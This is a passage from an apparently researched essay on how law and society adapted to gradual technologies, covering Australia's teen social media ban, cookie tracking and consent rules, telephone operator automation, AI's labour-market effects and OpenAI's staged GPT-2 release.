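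Other researchers found even less change. A University of Newcastle team followed 408 adolescents. Three months after the rule began, over 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the rule does not cover, so the rule may have had a small effect. A later survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 found that 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

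The government responded by strengthening enforcement. A bill in June 2026 proposed to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, about US$76 million (InternetUA, *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube*, 2026). The regulator was then preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (minister quoted in Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the law itself (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

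Xinhua reports that Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had moved towards laws similar to Australia's by June 2026. They did so before anyone could know whether Australia's rule improved children's mental health. Governments also copied one another's school phone bans before researchers could evaluate the results.

### Was it right to wait?

A defender of the slow response could say that legislators were right to wait while the evidence was weak. The average effects are small and may hide benefits for some teenagers, such as a gay teenager in a small town who finds friends online. Age checks also affect adults, who may have to show a document or their face to use a website they could otherwise use anonymously. Odgers worries that blaming social media draws attention away from other causes of young people's distress. Early rules can also be hard to correct. The American age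 threshold of 13 came from a privacy law written before social media existed, and platforms still used it 25 years later.

These are good reasons not to have banned teenagers from Facebook in 2008, but weaker reasons for having done nothing, because waiting is useful only if someone collects the missing evidence in the meantime. The survey data behind the college study were complete by spring 2008, but the study appeared in 2022. The delay was partly technical, since the older method of tracing the effect semester by semester shows no clear harm in these data, while methods from around 2020 do. But governments could also have required platforms to share data with independent researchers years earlier, without restricting users. The EU eventually did this for the largest platforms in the Digital Services Act.

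Australia acted on incomplete evidence and arranged to study the result through a two-year evaluation by the regulator and an independent review required by law. But the rule took effect nationwide on the same day, which left no Australians of the same age outside it for comparison. If some states had started a year before the others, researchers could have measured the rule's effect much as Braghieri and colleagues measured Facebook's.

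## Law against an established business model: online advertising

The legislators who set age limits for social media could not be sure what was harming teenagers. In online advertising, the troubling practice is tracking, which means recording what people do across many unrelated websites to choose advertisements for them. People lose privacy because companies they have never heard of learn what they read, buy and worry about. American officials could describe tracking exactly by 2000, while the industry was still small, but a remedy would have cut the income of the companies that depended on it.

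### How tracking and advertising auctions work

A cookie is a small text file that a website's server stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back on later visits, so a shop can remember what is in the visitor's basket. Normally only the server that placed a cookie can read it. An advertising network gets round this limit by supplying advertisements to thousands of sites, which lets it place and read its own cookie on all of them. This is called a third-party cookie because the network is separate from both the visitor and the site they chose to visit.

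In *Online Profiling* (2000), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, explained the method with an imaginary man called Joe Smith. Joe looks at golf bags on a sports shop's site. A hidden link in the page makes his browser request an advertisement from a network. The request includes the page's address, and the network stores a cookie with a unique number on his computer. Joe then searches for "Hawaii" on a travel site and looks at books about golf courses in an online bookshop. The same network serves both sites, so it adds both facts to the profile under his number. A week later, a news site shows him an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii. The network doesn't need his name, and it collects the information even if he never clicks on an advertisement.

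Many websites now sell advertising space by auction while the page loads. The site's ad server, the program that decides what fills each space, offers the space to an exchange. The exchange sends potential buyers a description of the page and the device, usually with an identifier for the reader. Each buyer's computer looks up the data it holds about her and makes a bid, and the highest bidder's advertisement appears, all within a fraction of a second. The losing bidders also learn that she visited the page.

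Advertising prices fall by half without cookie identifiers, according to research cited in an earlier version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). The paper studies how European privacy law changed the online advertising market.

### The warning of 2000

American online advertising revenue grew from $301 million in 1996 to $4.62 billion in 1999. By early 2000 the largest network, DoubleClick, had about 100 million profiles. Browsers could warn users about cookies but accepted them silently by default, so few people knew that anyone was tracking them.

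The FTC had studied online privacy since 1995, and in May 2000 it concluded that legislation was necessary. In July it turned to tracking in particular. Eight advertising networks with over 90% of the market had agreed on principles that required websites to tell visitors about tracking and give them a choice. The FTC praised the principles but recommended a "backstop" law. Only a law could bind the rest of the market, new companies, and any of the eight that later dropped out.

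One commissioner, Orson Swindle, dissented. He argued that the majority could not say who the remaining 10% were or show that they were doing real damage, and that new technical tools and industry promises were appearing every week. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, the Secretary of Commerce also questioned the need for new privacy laws. Congress did not pass the backstop law, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman said he preferred to enforce existing law.

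The officials understood tracking early, when it would have been easy to change. This was the reverse of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology only once it has become hard to change. But the officials could describe the practice much better than the harm, since most profiles were linked to a number rather than a name. Gradual growth also strengthened the case for waiting, because there was always some new development that might make a law unnecessary.

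### Europe requires consent

European Union law went further on paper. A 2002 directive let people opt out of cookies, and a 2009 amendment required websites to get consent before storing any cookies the service did not strictly need. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change largely to a scandal over Sony music CDs that secretly installed anti-piracy software on people's computers. The new wording covered anything a company stored on a user's device.

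Many websites ignored the amendment. One study followed sites for four years and found that 49% placed cookies before getting consent, and that the share breaking the rules did not fall.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied from 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption, and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Nouwens and colleagues point out that the regulation barely changed what websites had to do about cookies, since the EU's highest court later read the older definition of consent just as strictly. They think fear of the fines made websites hurry to comply.

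The hurry was real but brief. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a French user. They counted the outside companies, or vendors, that each site's pages contacted, including advertising networks, audience-measurement firms and social media companies.

| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
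| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of all vendors | −15% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Market concentration, all vendors | +17% | back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Concentration rose because websites that cut vendors were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller companies. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues also found fewer connections and higher concentration in a separate sample of 110,000 websites. A law meant to limit tracking therefore strengthened two of the largest trackers, at least for some months.

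The GDPR may still have been reducing vendor use after the rebound. Johnson and colleagues note that vendor use had been growing for over a decade and might have been higher still without the law, but they had no clean control group to measure this. Websites also had little reason to fear penalties in 2018. In a survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology for their work. The first GDPR fines for cookie practices came in December 2020, eleven years after the consent requirement was adopted, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

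### What consent banners do

Most websites responded to the law with a consent banner, the box that asks visitors to accept cookies. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used one of the five most common banner suppliers. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: consent was an explicit act, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance.

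They also ran an experiment with 40 people, using a browser plug-in to show eight consent banner designs on the pages participants visited. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the effects were large enough to explain why website operators care about banner design.

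Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site earns $2 per thousand advertisements with identifiers and $1 without, and that 60% of visitors consent when they can easily refuse. The site earns an average of $1.60 per thousand. If it hides the refusal button and consent rises to 82%, it earns $1.82, almost 14% more. The site earns this extra money every day it breaks the law, and it may never be fined.

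Later studies disagree about how much the banners have improved, partly because they measure different things. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, reconstructed old banners from web archives. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked whether websites respected a refusal.

| Study | Sample | Result |
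| --- | --- | --- |
| Nouwens and colleagues (2020) | 680 British sites using five suppliers | 11.8% met the minimum conditions |
| Nouwens and colleagues (2025) | 254,148 sites in 31 countries | 15% of banners met similar conditions |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 European sites with a banner throughout | 2.94% offered both accept and reject in 2018, 30.66% in 2024 |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | 97,000 sites popular in the EU | 65.4% of those offering refusal probably collected data anyway |

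A reject button is therefore weak evidence that tracking has stopped, and it doesn't guarantee that the banner presents the choice fairly. In the 2025 study, 72% of Danish banners had a reject option, but only 17% met the full standard, which also required accept and reject to be equally prominent.

The studies also reach different conclusions about whether enforcement works. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that fines or official guidance had affected compliance, while the choice of banner supplier explained 18% of the variation. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works for the French regulator, found that compliance was higher in countries with more enforcement cases (a correlation of 0.42) and in those that had published guidance (0.62).

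Their best evidence comes from France. On 31 December 2021, the regulator fined Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French sites had compliant banners, and by September another 22% did. No similar increase had followed the regulator's written recommendation in 2020 or the end of its grace period in 2021. Comparing countries at one point in time could easily miss such an effect, because Google changed its banner across the whole EU, including in countries whose regulators had done little. Given the timing, the large fines probably caused the increase in France, although nobody can observe what French sites would have done without them.

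The law also seems to reduce tracking itself. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 popular sites from ten countries. Visits from Germany and Spain led to 50.5% fewer tracker connections on average than visits from the other eight countries. In a smaller test of 36 sites, ignoring the banner in Germany led to 48.5% fewer connections than accepting it. People who click "accept" to dismiss the banner therefore give up much of the protection.

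South Korea also requires people to opt in, but 75.9% of the most popular Korean sites contacted at least one tracker, compared with 44.6% of German ones, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. Yu and colleagues rate enforcement as high only in Germany and Spain. Since both are in the EU, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of strict enforcement from the effects of other features of European law.

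### The attempt to get rid of the banners

People who have to answer the same question on every site will eventually click whatever makes it go away. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an alternative as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. People would set their preference once, and their browser would send it to every site. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) explain that an older scheme, which let browsers read websites' privacy policies automatically, never caught on, partly because no government pressed browser makers to support it.

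The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the browser article on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the removal followed intensive lobbying, and that the article was the only one in the package meant to make life easier for users as well as companies. Nineteen digital-rights groups asked the EU to restore the article.

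The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under this position, a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would need no consent for some cookies that measure or limit advertisements. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament could still bring the browser signal back.

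### One firm's prompt and another's promise

Apple changed tracking on iPhones much faster. It announced in June 2020 that every app would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and introduced the rule in April 2021. Apple wrote the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and controlled how they looked. If a user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier.

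Estimates of how many people agreed depend on who is counted. The analytics company Flurry estimated that about 4% of American users did in the first weeks, while AppsFlyer, which counted only people who had seen the prompt, found more than 40%. Quantcast, which supplies consent banners to websites, had reported consent from over 90% of users. Apps and websites differ, and Quantcast had an interest in a high number, but the design of the question probably explains much of the gap.

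Meta estimated that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or 8% to 9% of its 2021 revenue. Its revenue fell about 1% in 2022, but competition from TikTok and a weak advertising market also contributed. Revenue grew 16% in 2023, after Meta adapted its advertising to work with less data about individuals.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced the prompt. They found that the apps contained about as much tracking code as before, and that a few recognised phones by combining technical details instead of using the identifier. Apple also sells advertising, so it gained from restricting competitors. In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million because it considered the way Apple had implemented the prompt needlessly complicated and especially damaging to small publishers.

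In January 2020, Google made a similar promise to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser, within two years. It postponed the date three times, abandoned the plan in July 2024, and in April 2025 also dropped its plan to ask users about the cookies in a separate prompt. Apple's Safari had blocked these cookies by default since March 2020.

Google had an obvious reason to hesitate, since about four-fifths of its 2020 revenue came from advertising, while Apple earned most of its money from devices. But removing cookies also created a conflict between privacy and competition. Google learns a lot about people through its search engine, YouTube and email, while smaller advertising companies rely more on cookies. Britain's competition regulator worried that removing them would strengthen Google, as the GDPR had in the short run, and it supervised Google's plan from 2022.

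### The case against Google's advertising business

Competition law offered another way to change the industry. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and came to own both the leading ad server for publishers and the leading ad exchange. A publisher that wanted live bids from Google's exchange had to use Google's ad server. A policy called "First Look" let the exchange buy ad space before its competitors could bid, and "Last Look" let it see the best competing offer before making its own. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that such policies let Google overcharge publishers and control how they priced their space.

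Google's ad exchange launched in its later form in 2009. Texas and other states sued Google in December 2020, and the federal government and several states sued separately in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held an illegal monopoly, and ordered remedies on 2 September 2026. The remedies came about 17 years after the exchange launched and nearly six years after the Texas lawsuit, which set out much of the evidence.

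The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and ad server. Brinkema instead ordered changes to how Google runs them and called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's dominance to continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission had examined the same conduct and said that only a sale would solve the problem.

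Competition law was slow here, and the case concerned what publishers and advertisers paid, not the tracking of readers. Even a sale would not have stopped tracking, and a more competitive market might pass readers' data to more companies.

### What readers got in return

The industry's defenders reply that tracking paid for news, email, maps and video that people use without charge. If advertising prices halve without identifiers, a strict ban could close some small sites. In 2000 another FTC commissioner, Thomas Leary, wrote that people who refuse tracking should not have a legal right to "free-ride" on benefits that other people's data helps to pay for.

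This is a good argument that privacy costs money. But the halved price probably overstates the loss from a general ban on tracking, because it compares advertisements with and without identifiers in a market where advertisers can choose either. If no advertiser could track people, much of the money would probably move to advertisements chosen to suit the page, such as golf holidays beside an article about golf. Meta's recovery also suggests that large advertising companies can adjust, though small publishers may find it harder.

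Leary's argument also depends on people knowing what they are exchanging, but most of the banners in the 2025 study did not present the choice fairly. The law did help: refusal buttons are about ten times as common as in 2018, and Europeans who ignore the banner encounter fewer trackers. That counts as adaptation, but a modest amount for a consent rule that dates from 2009.

### Why the business model outlasted the rules

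Lock-in worked here mainly through prices. A publisher that gave up tracking while its competitors kept it would have had to sell its ad space for much less. Even a publisher that disliked tracking therefore had a reason to continue, unless a rule or browser setting applied to everyone at once.

A few large companies also had much more reason to lobby than readers did, because they knew exactly what such a rule would cost them, while each reader's loss of privacy was small and hardly noticeable. The companies could accept banners because websites design their own and can make refusal tedious. A binding browser signal would have taken that control away from websites.

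By 2024 American online advertising revenue had reached about $259 billion, more than fifty times the 1999 figure. A law in 2000 would have applied to a few young companies, most of which had already promised to follow similar principles. Faster growth might have brought lock-in sooner, so this history does not establish that slow growth made control harder. But governments had warning, since the FTC had described the practice, identified the gap in self-regulation and outlined a law nine years before Google's exchange opened.

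## Workers and employers under slow automation

Workers can rarely carry on as before when their employer buys a machine that does their job, whereas publishers and advertising companies largely could while Europe wrote its privacy rules. Displaced workers have to find other work or learn new skills, and since both can take years, a slow rollout should help them more than most people. The American telephone system is an unusually good test of this because it automated the same job in hundreds of cities at different times.

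### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, callers gave the number to a telephone operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job in 1920, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). Around that time AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, began replacing local operators with mechanical switches. Callers then dialed numbers themselves, and the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call.

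Dial service spread very slowly across the country, reaching 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but not the whole network until 1978. The reasons were organizational and economic, not a wish to spare the operators. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that nearly everything else AT&T did had developed around its operators, so the company first had to adapt its business and the new technology to each other. Even then, the switches only paid for themselves in larger markets.

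In any one city, though, the change was sudden. A telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but the switch, called a cutover, took a few minutes. In smaller cities it usually covered every subscriber at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't have one until March 1939. After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately dropped by 50% to 80%.

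Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from company records and old newspapers and used the census to track the operators. Women are hard to follow between censuses because most changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to find about 27,000 operators again ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had a cutover during the decade with operators in cities that did not. They also compared each group with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, so that they would not mistake a general slump in one city for an effect of the dial.

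| Effect of a cutover, ten years later (percentage points) | All operators | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 26 or over at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.7 | −5.0 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +9.0 |

Stricter comparisons of each operator with her own matched neighbours give similar but less precise results. The average effects are fairly small because most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. Older women, many of whom had made the job a career, lost the most. A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, traced 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 had neither. Many of the 78 had spent time unemployed, and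 many earned less than before.

### The young women who came after them

Girls who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed (up 0.03 points). Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired.

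Some of the new jobs were worse. The occupations of young working women paid about 1% less on average after a cutover, and about 2% less for those under 21. The employment result is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points, which does not quite rule out one fewer young woman in work for every operator's job lost. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after cutovers.

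If the slow national rollout helped, cities with late cutovers should have coped better, since they had up to twenty years to watch the early ones. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the effects on young women were much the same in both decades of cutovers. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the measured effect on employment was already close to zero in the early cities, and the late cutovers coincided with the Depression. Outcomes for displaced operators had much more room to improve, but Feigenbaum and Gross combined the two decades in those results, so they don't show whether operators displaced later fared better.

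Schooling probably helped the younger women more than the pace of the rollout did. Women born in 1890 averaged a little over eight years of education and women born in 1925 nearly eleven, which made many more of them employable in offices. But high schools were already expanding across the country for other reasons before dial service arrived, and a city's switch to dial had no measurable effect on how many young women there stayed in school.

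### When skills do not transfer

Older workers do not always do worse than younger ones when technology changes. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared how American men moved into growing occupations after two waves of invention: the spread of electricity and assembly lines in factories after 1900, and the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980.

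After 1900, employment in the occupations that benefited most rose quickly, and men over 30 moved into them nearly as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within ten years, but relative employment grew only after 2000, and almost all of the growth came from the young. Pay rose first, so employers already wanted these workers and could not hire enough of them. If computers had simply spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

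Adão and colleagues explain the difference by skill specificity, which is how much the skills needed in a growing occupation differ from those used elsewhere. A craftsman in 1900 could learn to run a factory machine without starting again, but few jobs in 1980 were anything like programming. When experienced workers cannot move, pay in the new occupations stays high, young people train for them, and the workforce changes as one generation replaces another. The researchers had to use modern ratings of what each occupation involves even for 1900, and they accept that skills may not account for the whole difference.

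A simplified version of their model gives an idea of how long this takes. They assume that a worker aged 29 expects to work for another 36 years, so about one worker in 36 leaves each year. If only newcomers enter the new occupations, the change is complete to the extent that newcomers have replaced everyone else:

N(t) = 1 − e^(−t/36)

N is the share of the workforce that started working after the invention, and t is the number of years since the invention. N reaches 24% after ten years, 43% after twenty and 50% after twenty-five. People who were already working at the time of the invention experience only half of the eventual change, on average, over the rest of their careers. Adão and colleagues' full model, in which pay also responds, produces about the same result for computers.

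### How slow is slow enough?

This work is about people entering growing occupations, and it doesn't say how slowly an old occupation would have to shrink to spare the people in it. Similar arithmetic gives a rough answer, though. If workers cannot move to an equally good job, their employer can avoid dismissing anyone only by cutting jobs no faster than people leave by choice or retire. If a share e leaves every year and the employer hires nobody, cutting a share c of the jobs takes

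T = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − e)

years.

| Share of workers leaving each year | Years to cut half the jobs | Years to cut 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8% (one in 36, retirement only) | 25 | 57 |
| 10% | 7 | 15 |
| 40% (the highest turnover AT&T recorded among operators) | 1.4 | 3 |

The national rollout of dial telephone service took nearly sixty years, about as long as an occupation needs to shrink by 80% through retirement alone. Operators still lost their jobs because each worked at a single exchange, which switched to dial in an afternoon.

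Reducing the workforce over three years in each city, about as long as the companies spent preparing for a cutover, could have avoided many of the dismissals. It would not have avoided all of them, because women who had made a career of the work left much less often than those who stayed a year or two. It might also have been impractical if everyone's telephone changed on the same day, because the city could hardly have run on half a switchboard before then.

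An employer who shrinks the workforce this way has to stop hiring, which hurts the next people who would have wanted the job. Whether a slow rollout limits the harm to workers in general therefore depends on whether these newcomers can find other work. Most newcomers in the 1920s and 1930s were able to.

### AI that improves steadily

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, tests whether AI's ability to do people's work improves gradually. It distinguishes two patterns. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at some kind of task to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at almost everything at once.

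The researchers chose more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work tasks, all of which involve text and might take at least 10% less time with a language model. They had 41 models attempt about 12,000 examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings. A score of at least 7 out of 9 meant a manager could use the answer without editing it.

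On average, the models reached that score 60% of the time. Task length made surprisingly little difference. If the success rate on a task was 60%, it was about 7 percentage points lower on a task that takes a person ten times as long. The same calculation on earlier data from METR, which tests AI systems mostly on software and research tasks, gives a drop of about 26 points. When length matters this little, a better model improves on short and long tasks together instead of suddenly becoming able to do one kind.

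Progress was also fast. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, their success rates on most tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, but the projection would be too slow if progress has sped up since their data ended.

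I think the finding is solid for the kind of work tested. Every task was self-contained and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so the study is less informative about jobs that involve searching through files or going back and forth with colleagues.

Mertens and colleagues infer that workers, firms and governments have several years to adapt, because a rising tide is predictable. The ratings do not establish this separate claim. They acknowledge that they measured what models can do, not whether employers use them. Job losses can be sudden even when a technology improves gradually. Mechanical telephone switches improved over decades, but each city's operators lost their jobs within minutes.

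Suppose an insurance office needs people to check its letters until 95% of an AI model's drafts are usable. While the model improves from 65% to 94%, the office keeps its checkers, perhaps with less to do. After the next small improvement, they could all lose their jobs. Offices with different requirements would reach this point at different times, which would spread out the losses, but many of them buy the same few models. Workers also have fewer places to go when AI improves at many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues point out that moving to text-based tasks that AI does badly today may not protect people, since AI is likely to get better at those too.

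### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records are a better guide to what employers have done so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data on between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the sample throughout. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no sign of mass job losses.

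Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in earlier data, which ran to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

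The opposite happened to the telephone operators, among whom older women lost the most and the next generation mostly found other work. The difference may be that a cutover removed most of an exchange's jobs in one day, while a firm that adopts AI gradually can keep its staff and leave vacancies unfilled. Gradual adoption would then protect people who already have jobs but make it harder for others to get one. Other work has not fully made up for this at the ADP firms, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown.

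AI may not be the cause of the decline in entry-level hiring, or not the only one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Others have blamed the rise in interest rates, which made firms hire less. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers answered that interest rates affect employment overall but poorly explain the especially large decline in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

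Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours in any of the occupations by 2024, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This fits the American results for experienced workers quite well. It is less informative about young people whom firms never hired, and the Danish data end about a year and a half before the latest American figures.

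### Did anyone use the time to retrain workers?

There is a good theoretical case that slower automation helps workers retrain. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which retraining programmes for displaced workers have a limited number of places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people lose their jobs and the programmes can take 10,000 a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, everyone gets a place straight away, but if they come within two years, most people have to wait. In the model, some of those who wait become discouraged and leave the labour force permanently, so a faster transition does lasting damage even though the final level of automation is the same.

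A government gains nothing from the delay if it has no programme places to offer. It has less reason to want the delay if it quickly adds places when many people need them.

As computers spread, the United States spent a smaller share of national income on helping people train for or find new jobs. The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) put this federal spending at about 0.1% of national income, less than half the share thirty years earlier. One of the programmes, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It never covered workers who lost their jobs to automation, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

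More money might not have been enough. The economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that Trade Adjustment Assistance raised participants' earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. But in a large randomised trial of the government's general job-training programme, people who could get funding for training earned little or no more within 30 months than people who could only get help with their job search.

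Before the cutovers, telephone companies also asked local businesses to find work for their operators. Many of the Danish employers ran courses on using chatbots. These may help workers keep their current jobs but do not prepare them for different ones.

Most of the adjustment may again fall to schools, colleges and people who have not started work yet. *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) describes two possibilities for AI. If people can use it with the skills they already have, as seems to be the case for some uses of language models, experienced workers could adapt faster than they did to computers. If more advanced AI requires very specific skills, the change will be slow and will depend mainly on new workers. That would be a problem, because firms in the exposed occupations have been hiring fewer new workers.

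## Schools, courts and regulators facing AI released in steps, 2019 to 2026

Schools and legislatures had more warning about AI that writes than most employers did. OpenAI began releasing such systems in steps in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, and said this was partly to give society time to adapt.

### GPT-2's nine months

GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model for fear of malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It would publish a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI released the larger versions over the following nine months. The table gives each version's number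 of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and the average credibility rating that people in a Cornell University survey gave its text.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped the delay in releasing GPT-2 had given researchers a chance to reduce misuse and the public time to get used to mistrusting "everything they read a little more". Facebook and the telephone companies had never spread out a rollout to give people time to adapt, so GPT-2 is a more direct test of whether gradual rollout helps society do so.

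OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Staff could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it then produced consistent propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

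An accuracy of 95% is too low for an AI detector. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by a model, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 950 of the AI essays but also 450 of the human-written ones, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. At 99.9%, it would flag only nine human-written essays.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones. People who learn to spot one generation of fakes may likewise struggle with the next. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in May by publishing sample text from all four versions, which let outsiders study the writing of the two larger models it was still withholding.

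The people who used the time were mostly AI researchers. Four universities and institutes studied persuasion, extremism, bias and detection under agreements with OpenAI. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their own model, Grover. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, and wrote in its report that the education system might need to track how a text was produced, such as how long it took to write. But none of the four partners was a school system, an examination board or a regulator, and OpenAI's month-by-month timeline records no change in any institution's rules outside AI research.

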